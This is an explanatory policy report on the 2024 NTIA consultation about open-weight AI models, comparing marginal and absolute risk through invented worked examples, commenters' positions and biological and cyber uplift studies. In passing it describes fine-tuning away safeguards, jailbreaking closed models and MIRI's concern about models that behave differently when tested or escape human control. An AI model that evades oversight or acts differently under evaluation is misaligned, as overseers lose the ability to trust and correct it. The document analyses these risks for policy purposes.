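# Marginal and absolute risk in the 2024 NTIA consultation on open-weight AI models

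## The 2024 consultation and two ways to measure risk

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024 it asked the public how the government should treat powerful open-weight AI models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an app, a website or a programming interface. Many respondents wanted NTIA to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older tools already make possible. Others wanted NTIA to consider the harm a model could help cause, whatever else is available. A model can be low-risk by the first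 measure and high-risk by the second.

### The mandate

The consultation originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who runs NTIA, so the work went to that agency. The Secretary had to seek comment on the risks from people who fine-tune open-weight models (train them further on new data) or remove their safeguards, on the models' benefits to innovation and research, including AI safety research, and on voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage those risks and benefits.

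Section 4.6 applied only to what the order calls "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control by deception.

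Two details of this wording matter to the later dispute. First, a model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards against the dangerous uses, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not take it out of scope. Second, the definition is almost entirely about what a model can do and does not mention rival products, but "lowering the barrier" implies a comparison, and the order does not specify which one. A non-expert with the model might do better than a non-expert with nothing, but no better than one with a search engine.

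President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The consultation was already over, so the definition still establishes what the commenters were writing about.

### The request for comment

NTIA launched its request for comments on 21 February 2024 (NTIA, 2024). In the Department of Commerce press release, *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, NTIA administrator Alan Davidson said that open-weight models could "unleash innovation" and that "that same accessibility also poses serious risks". Commenters had thirty days from publication in the Federal Register, and NTIA gave the deadline as 27 March. On 5 April, NTIA announced it had received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024), which make up the docket, the public file of the consultation.

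NTIA's request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contains nine numbered questions, most with several parts, and NTIA asked for comparisons in several of them. Question 2 begins with how the risks of making weights widely available compare with the risks of weights that stay private. In part 2(d), NTIA asked whether states or other actors could use public weights in novel ways to create or worsen security risks, and how these risks compare with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". Question 3 covers benefits, again compared with fully closed models. In question 1(b), NTIA asked how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, which determines how long a closed model stays ahead as a point of comparison.

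Other questions allowed a different kind of answer. NTIA asked in 2(f) which risks were the most severe, and in 5(d) whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation. Elsewhere in the order, Biden had imposed reporting duties on developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and NTIA asked in 8(b) whether such a fixed cutoff would remain useful for limiting risk. In 8(c) it invited suggestions for more durable risk metrics. Question 7(i) mentions "responsible capability scaling policies" and "preparedness frameworks", which are company policies that tie safeguards to set levels of capability.

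So the request encouraged comparison but did not require it, and commenters could skip questions. A commenter who compared open-weight models with search engines may have done so out of conviction or because question 2(d) called for that comparison.

### What changes when the weights are public

Both sides of the dispute agree on what release allows. A user who has the weights can change the existing model instead of training one from scratch. In its later report to the President, NTIA listed several methods besides fine-tuning, including pruning (removing some of the parameters) and merging several models into one, and noted that they typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model. A hospital can use this access to adapt a model to its own notes, and an attacker can use it to train away the model's refusals.

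Removing safeguards takes few resources, and only one person or team has to do it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. They add, however, that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

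Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. They "jailbreak" the models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell a fine-tuning service that customers can use to weaken the safeguards, as NTIA acknowledged. But the developer of a closed model still controls access to the weights, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the developer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling access and keeping weights private, but the mechanism it describes does not depend on that interest. The same privacy that hides attackers also benefits banks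 and clinics, which can run a model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone.

The last change is that release becomes permanent. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control. Even when a model is on an ordinary hosting site, taking it down works only partly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, removing models from sites such as Hugging Face stops many casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone, because each user decides whether to install an update. Keeping a model closed, by contrast, is reversible, since the company can open it later if it proves harmless.

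The release of a model's weights is permanent, so testing beforehand matters a great deal, but such tests may understate what the model will eventually do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, wrote in its comment that a model that looks harmless at release may not stay so, because better prompting, added tools and further fine-tuning can all raise its abilities later (MIRI, 2024).

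### One invented case, two measures

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between releasing a model and not releasing it. The situation without the release is the baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which baseline the assessor picks. In their comment, scholars at Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had built a framework around the same idea.

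An invented case shows how. Suppose that 100 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year. With web search alone, 10 of them succeed. When a closed model with safeguards is also available, 12 succeed. With an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove, 15 succeed. The marginal risk of releasing the open-weight model is then 15 minus the number who would have succeeded anyway:

| What attackers already have (invented figures) | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added by the release |
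|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Web search and a guarded closed model | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| The same, plus an equally capable open-weight model | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, but a regulator who tolerated an addition of at most 4 would block it if they used the first baseline and permit it if they used any of the others. The result also depends on the order of release. If two equal open-weight models are released a month apart, the first adds 3 to what search and the closed model allow, and the second adds nothing.

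Absolute risk, the second measure, is the harm a model could help cause, judged against a fixed limit. For the open-weight model, only the 15 matters. If the limit is 13, that model fails in all three rows, including the one where blocking it would prevent no attacks, while the closed model passes at 12. If the limit is 20, the open-weight model passes in all three rows, including the one where it adds the most attacks. A fixed limit is therefore not always the stricter test. Unlike with marginal risk, the verdict on a model does not change when a competitor releases something.

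In practice the baseline is often vague. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a later study of company policies, lists other possible baselines, including human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently state which they mean. In the invented case, the marginal risk is 5 against the first of these baselines and 3 or 0 against the second.

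The same percentage can describe increases of different sizes. Rises from 10 successes to 15 and from 2 to 3 are both increases of 50%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase as an amount instead of a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. An increase stated as an amount is still marginal risk, because it is measured from a baseline.

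The invented case is also simpler than any real one. It holds the number of attempts at 100, although more people might try if the method were easier. With 120 attempts at the same success rate, 18 would succeed. It also treats every successful attack as equally bad, which may be acceptable for phishing emails but isn't for pandemics. Finally, it assumes that the three figures are known, but for most attacks nobody knows them. Testers instead measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, beyond what that person's other resources provide.

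This report uses "absolute risk" as a descriptive term. Commenters who favoured a fixed standard mostly spoke of thresholds, catastrophic risk or confidence in safety. MIRI, for example, wrote that releasing weights is appropriate only if one can be confident that it "will not cause significant harm", and warned of models that grow past "acceptable risk thresholds". Later authors use the phrase "absolute risk" in a slightly different sense. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* uses it to mean the total amount of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies it to risk across the whole field of AI systems, which might rise unnoticed while developers measure each model against a moving baseline.

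OpenAI used both measures in its comment to NTIA. It said that it rates its models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of danger, and that it will not deploy one rated High or Critical unless safeguards bring the rating down to Medium, which is a fixed limit on absolute risk. As an example of this framework at work, it cited a study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, and reported the result as "no significant marginal risk".

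## The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, laid out a method for estimating how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse. The paper came out on 27 February, six days after NTIA opened its consultation, and Meta and GitHub cited it in their comments. Most of the 25 authors were academics. Others worked for Meta, which releases open-weight models, for GitHub and Hugging Face, which host them, or for non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They noted that their views were not necessarily those of their employers.

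Proponents of assessing marginal risk thought researchers were reaching opposite conclusions because they were answering different questions. One team had shown that open-weight language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Another had pointed out that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right, because a model can provide this information without adding to what people can already find online.

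### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The assessor takes one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of doing harm. For spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), the six steps would go roughly as follows:

1. Threat identification: who would do the harm, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer who leaves the writing to a model is a different threat from a state agency.
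2. Existing risk: how much harm phishing does without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: what already stops phishing, such as spam filters and criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences. If the filters catch AI-written emails as reliably as human ones, the models may add little.
5. Ease of defending against new risk: whether people could improve the defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
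6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what has to be true for the result to hold, for example that filters keep pace with better models.

In the fourth step, the assessor can also compare the open-weight model with a closed one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, because its safeguards may work badly. In the invented case above, the release led to 3 more successful attacks than a closed model with safeguards allowed. If attackers could easily get around those safeguards, the closed model would help them almost as much as the open-weight one, and the difference would shrink towards zero.

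In its comment to NTIA, Meta (2024) cited work by Andy Zou and colleagues as evidence that closed models' safeguards are fallible. Kapoor and colleagues list the same work among the research that open-weight models made possible, because attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. They do not discuss the possibility that some of the weakness of closed models is itself a result of earlier open releases. If it is, an assessor who takes that weakness as given would understate how much risk open release as a whole has added.

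### The review of seven studies

For each of seven misuse vectors, Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study that discussed openness and checked how fully it covered the six steps. Six of the seven studies did not cover them fully. The table shows how they rated each study on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, and the main gap they found there.

| Misuse vector | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap |
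|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Absent | Whether open-weight models help scammers get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
| Cyberattacks using malware | Absent | Any incident to which open-weight models contributed, or a comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | Absent | The cost of spreading false content, as opposed to writing it |
| Biological attacks | Absent | A comparison with information already on the internet |
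| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | A direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Fake intimate images | Partial | A comparison with closed models and image-editing software |
| Child sexual abuse material | Complete | None |

The review stresses that a gap does not make a study flawed. Studies did not have to compare open-weight models with anything else to be included, so it is unsurprising that several did not. The review also covered only one study per misuse vector. It is good evidence that these studies had not measured marginal risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is low, because the missing comparisons could have shown either a high or a low marginal risk.

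The complete study was by David Thiel and colleagues, who examined computer-generated child sexual abuse material in 2023. They found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analysed, and that most of the generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight image models. They described the existing defences, including criminal law and the databases of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. Open-weight models added to the risk, they found, because offenders could create new images of children who had already suffered abuse, or claim that genuine images were generated, and because moderators and police had more material to sort through to find real victims. Thiel and colleagues also explained the shortcomings of other possible defences, such as removing abuse images from training data and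 adding watermarks that are harder to remove.

### Two trial assessments

Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two preliminary assessments of their own, and the results differed sharply.

The first was about automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had such tools long before language models, and they have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one failure does not expose everything. According to the paper, there was no known evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open-weight models. In the paper's own test, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in the same piece of code. OpenAI could in principle monitor such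 requests to ChatGPT, but a programmer checking code and an attacker looking for a way in may ask the same question. The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low.

They state openly that they reached this conclusion by assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

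The second assessment dealt with fake sexual images of real people. People had made these with image-editing software long before open-weight models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight models added the ability to create images of a chosen person, in a form that non-experts could use once somebody had shared an adapted model. Developers of closed image models can enforce restrictions, but users of open-weight models can easily remove them. Several incidents had already caused clear harm, and the assessment concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

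They did not conclude that governments should try to stop the spread of general image models. They thought containment was generally not feasible, because many of these models are already in circulation and run on a phone or laptop. They favoured action against models adapted specifically for this abuse and against the distribution of the images, but were unsure how well new laws would work when people can share the images anonymously or through encrypted services.

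### The cyber assumptions in 2026

The first assessment's assumptions about finding flaws have held up fairly well. In early November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, said AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws.

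Using AI to defend a working organisation has proved harder. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, wrote in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (quoted in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He explained that an attacker's AI tool gets a clear signal, because the attack either works or fails, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. Defensive work often has no clear measure of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step.

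On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, larger and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It largely attributed this to automated attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The NCSC added that the attacks were easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

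The NCSC's findings undermine the assumption that the balance would stay roughly stable, but they do not prove the 2024 assessment wrong. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the detection of software flaws, while the NCSC was describing AI agents that carry out attacks, often against weaknesses such as a forgotten access key. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves complained that researchers lump different cyber threats together. Still, a "low" rating for one cyber threat in early 2024 is poor evidence about cyber misuse in general in late 2026.

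It is unclear how much of the rise is due to open-weight models, because the NCSC named them alongside illegally resold access and did not say how many attackers used each. If open-weight models disappeared, some attackers would probably buy resold access instead, so the marginal risk relative to closed models is smaller than the total rise, possibly much smaller. The absence of new techniques does not mean that the marginal risk is zero, however, since cheap models may lead to more attempts.

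### From evidence to rules

Kapoor, Bommasani and 14 of their co-authors made the argument to NTIA in the Stanford HAI comment, which 21 people from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions signed in a personal capacity. They asked NTIA to have government agencies assess marginal risk, to fund research on it and to build such assessments into government purchasing. They argued that anyone who claims open-weight models pose unique or unprecedented risks has to show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models.

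By that standard, the signatories saw too little evidence for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation. They considered the risks from child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images significant and accepted that concern about other misuse was warranted. However, they wanted any substantive requirements for developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence". They also warned that some rules would burden open developers more than closed ones. If developers were legally liable for what others do with their models, for example, a company that had released its weights would be responsible for uses it could not easily control. Such rules might concentrate economic power in a few developers of closed models.

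Even where the evidence was strong, they thought the best place to intervene might be downstream, after the model has produced something and before it does harm. Measures there also work against misuse of closed models, since a platform can remove fake intimate images without knowing which model made them. The NCSC's experience supports this argument up to a point. Ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw, but many organisations had not adopted that practice, even though it was already well known.

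The demand for substantial evidence also has a drawback. The best evidence of marginal risk in 2024, on abuse material and fake intimate images, came from harm that had already happened. A regulator who waited for such evidence in every field would often act after the weights were in circulation. Platforms can still protect many later victims of fake images, but the first proven case involving a weapon capable of mass casualties could be a catastrophe.

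### Who backed the test

Several companies supported marginal risk, and some had a commercial interest in open release. They did not all mean the same thing by it.

Meta, which had released Llama 2, told NTIA to apply a "marginal risk analysis" that compares open-weight models with both older technologies and closed models. Using phishing as an example, it argued that language models do not necessarily increase the risk, because harm occurs only when someone acts on the email. This argument is weak because if a model lets scammers send more convincing emails to more people, more people may act on them. Kapoor and colleagues had found only that the phishing study lacked evidence of marginal risk, not that there was none. Meta made a stronger argument that closed models are not automatically safer, since thieves or insiders can leak their weights. It also said it had limited access to its audio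 model Audiobox to a small group of researchers because of concerns about voice impersonation.

GitHub (2024), a Microsoft-owned platform where developers share software and AI models, was more specific about the baseline. It wanted NTIA to compare open-weight models with other AI models, and "not counterfactually as if no AI capability exists". As the invented case showed, this baseline can lower the marginal risk considerably. GitHub concluded that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. It acknowledged that malicious use of open-weight models adds some risk, but distinguished between attackers. A release may help states little because they can build powerful models themselves, but it could give more help to smaller groups and individuals, who may be unable to. GitHub saw no marginal risk from openness for careless use, such as deploying a biased or unreliable system.

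Microsoft (2024) had interests on both sides, as a partner of OpenAI and as the owner of Azure, a cloud service that offered Llama 2. It recommended assessing the marginal risk of making weights available "compared to existing systems". If a model poses no greater risk than information already on the internet, Microsoft reasoned, it may not matter how widely the model spreads. But it made an exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, where it favoured a limit on absolute risk. The potential harm from these might be so great that certain capabilities should trigger obligations, such as licensing or export restrictions, however widely the developer distributes the model.

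The Kapoor paper's co-authors included two employees of CDT, one of Mozilla AI, and the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. CDT and Mozilla also drafted a joint letter for the consultation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Open Source Initiative signed the letter.

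In March 2024 Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, told a panel that the agency had already learned "the importance of focusing on the marginal or differential risks and benefits", as quoted in CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*.

### Limits of the framework

Kapoor and colleagues did not present their framework as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh marginal risk against marginal benefits, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Release might still be worthwhile when marginal risk is considerable, or unwise when it is low. They describe the benefits of openness at length, including more competition, easier research and better protection for private data, but admit that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Anyone comparing risks and benefits in 2024 would have lacked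 good figures for both.

The framework also does not cover "unknown unknowns". An assessor begins by naming a threat, so the assessment leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. This matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the release of open weights is permanent. Even when an assessor identifies a good defence, someone still has to put it in place. To reduce the number of fake intimate images, for instance, model developers would have to coordinate with social media companies and with the sites that host adapted models.

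A footnote in the paper excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The paper's method is for assessing intentional misuse, in which a person uses a model to help do harm. It was not designed for cases where a model causes harm that no person intended. Yet the executive order lists evading human control among its examples of serious risk.

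## The case for judging a model by the harm it could help cause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to NTIA mainly about powerful AI systems escaping human control, the danger that Kapoor and colleagues had left out of their framework. MIRI (2024) also covered misuse by malicious or careless people. It thought the models of early 2024 probably posed no catastrophic risk of either kind because they were not capable enough. It saw value in opening them so that outside researchers could study how they work and how to make them safer. But it wanted its standard, which requires confidence that a release will not cause significant harm, to set the precedent for later models.

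### MIRI's standard for release

MIRI doubted that anyone could yet have that confidence about a powerful model. Developers had no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training it, or to rule out an ability afterwards. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently, and MIRI pointed to an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even a sound test covers only the current version of a model, and later fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities at a fraction of the original training cost.

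MIRI proposed a test for misuse in which an evaluator uses every feasible enhancement to try to get the model's help with a dangerous task. If the model gives no meaningful help, and the evaluator has good reason to think the test drew out its full abilities, the developer may consider the model safe to release. The test still involves a comparison with other sources, because help means little if a person could easily get it elsewhere. MIRI made such a comparison when it argued that models may be more useful to attackers than search engines, since they can combine information and tailor it to the user. But its test made no exception for a model when competing models give the same help.

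MIRI also argued that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies implied that sufficiently powerful models would have to stay closed. The companies planned to make more capable models safe through security, monitoring and safety training, and nobody can rely on any of these once the weights are public.

### OpenAI's tests before release

OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risk only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. If the risk was high, it wanted them to put safeguards in place before release, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. OpenAI thought that cheaper models posed relatively little risk, and that assessing them could use up much of their budgets and discourage innovation.

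A cost cutoff of this kind exempts more powerful models as training gets cheaper. According to MIRI, the computing needed to train an equally powerful model halves about every eight months. At that rate, and with steady computing prices, a model that cost $400 million to train in 2024 would cost about $50 million two years later and fall outside OpenAI's rule, even though it would be just as powerful.

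OpenAI said that tests for open-weight releases should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify the model, including fine-tuning. If a future model posed severe risks, the remedy might lie outside the model, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders or early access for companies that defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's fixed risk levels are compatible with its finding of "no significant marginal risk" from GPT-4 in biology, because a fixed limit can be set on uplift. The limit stays fixed as long as every model is compared with the same baseline.

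### Pandemics, export controls and China

In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted much of the case for marginal risk, agreeing that the added risk matters and conceding that small studies had found no statistically significant help from language models in planning biological attacks. But it considered the models of 2024 a poor guide to later ones and wanted the government to plan ahead.

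The centre singled out models that could make it substantially easier to bring back dangerous viruses capable of starting a pandemic, or to create new ones. It wanted the government to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access to a model exceed the benefits. It recommended that agencies prepare narrow export controls but not impose them yet. It also wanted them to ask whether similarly dangerous models would be readily available from sources the United States cannot control, so even this proposal for limits took marginal risk into account.

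The centre's comment also illustrates MIRI's worry about modification. The developers of Evo, an open biology model, excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Less than a month after the release, someone had trained it further on data from a class of viruses that infect humans.

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, recommends improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

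Withers (2024) wrote *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Withers shared MIRI's concerns that release is permanent and safeguards can be removed, but judged models partly by comparison with Chinese ones. Withers suggested that while the United States led, it might encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced American capabilities. Under such a policy, the level of capability acceptable for release would rise whenever Chinese developers caught up.

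### Who has to prove what

MIRI and the Stanford-led group disagreed more about what to do when evidence is missing than about the models of 2024. The Stanford signatories wanted anyone who claims that open-weight models pose a special risk to demonstrate it. MIRI put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their tests draw out a model's full abilities, that the test tasks measure the dangerous ones, and that the tests cover every way the model could cause unacceptable harm. MIRI also argued on moral grounds that developers should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

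When there is no good evidence either way, the Stanford rule allows a powerful model's weights to be released, while MIRI's does not. Release is permanent, which favours MIRI's rule, but delay also has drawbacks. MIRI acknowledged that restricting access hampers outside safety research, and suggested that the government fund ways for researchers to study models' internals without the weights being published.

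A bigger problem is that developers may be unable to meet MIRI's standard. MIRI wrote that gaining confidence that a model lacks certain capabilities is "not currently feasible". Taken literally, this rules out releasing any powerful model. The decision then depends on which models count as powerful, which MIRI did not specify.

### How small additions accumulate

A common objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. In the invented case, 12 of 100 attackers succeed with web search and a guarded closed model, and the release of an open-weight model, A, raises this to 15. Suppose two more capable open-weight models, B and C, follow and raise the number to 18 and then 21.

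| Release (invented figures) | Successes afterwards | Added to the previous level | Added to the level without open-weight models | Fixed limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 3 | 3 | Passes |
| Model B | 18 | 3 | 6 | Passes |
| Model C | 21 | 3 | 9 | Fails |

A regulator who lets each new model add at most 4 successful attackers to the previous model's total would permit all three. The rule would never stop a series of increases this size, and after ten such releases 42 attackers would succeed. A fixed limit of 20 successful attackers would block model C.

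The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that developers who keep accepting small marginal risks could inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology. It proposes setting a stable threshold for tolerable risk before analysing marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last "bad risk management policy", because a developer cannot withdraw the weights if a comparison proves mistaken.

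Supporters of marginal risk have a good reply when the new model is a copy, because blocking it prevents no attacks. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when a model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But blocking a copy also does little harm to legitimate users, who can use the existing model instead, and NTIA later warned against treating the existence of equally unsafe systems as a reason to release another. Moreover, model C in the table is not a copy, and blocking it would prevent 3 successful attacks for every 100 attempts.

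Another reply is that marginal risk does not require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to establish how much harm occurs without open-weight models. Measured from that baseline, the releases add 3, 6 and 9 successes, so a tolerance of 4 would rule out model B. The objection therefore applies to GitHub's preferred baseline, other available AI models, but not to every form of marginal risk. If the baseline is frozen, a marginal limit can be equivalent to an absolute one, since allowing 8 successes above a baseline of 12 is the same as setting a fixed limit of 20. The Kapoor framework does not specify when to freeze the baseline or how large an addition to tolerate.

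Tse and colleagues propose matching precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models, with intensive testing for releases that exceed them and lighter measures for those well below. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. A model well below them in 2026 could be more capable than any model of 2024 and still get only light scrutiny. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at release does not settle how much harm a model could cause downstream.

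### Early studies of biological uplift

Biology is a useful test of both measures, because researchers have run controlled studies of uplift and the possible harm is enormous. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams at the research institute RAND play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. According to the training company AI CERTs, plans written with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

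OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students did five written research tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists in that half used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. With GPT-4, accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

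Although the study measured uplift, the researchers also used a fixed threshold. They counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level they treated as grounds for greater concern. More people with GPT-4 than without it reached that level on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant.

OpenAI was more cautious in this study than in its comment two months later. The researchers called the uplift mild and inconclusive, noted that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and thought GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. A reader of the comment could take "no significant marginal risk" as a finding of safety, when the study had only failed to establish an effect.

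### Uplift in 2025 and 2026

Novices have done much better on computer-based tasks with later models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

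Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This finding lowers the estimated marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open-weight model, but under an absolute-risk standard it is evidence against the closed models as well.

Results in the laboratory were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on tasks that modelled parts of virus research, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group generally got further through the individual steps, and a pooled analysis estimated its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range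 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It was still the largest test of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had been smaller or shorter.

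Even a precise measure of uplift does not give the absolute risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the wet-lab trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A regulator would need to know the original likelihood to tell whether the doubled risk exceeded a fixed limit.

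The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Both 2026 papers tested models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus that causes human disease. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

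### Both measures applied to one model

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it considered both absolute and marginal risk, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For absolute risk, it asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For marginal risk, it asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

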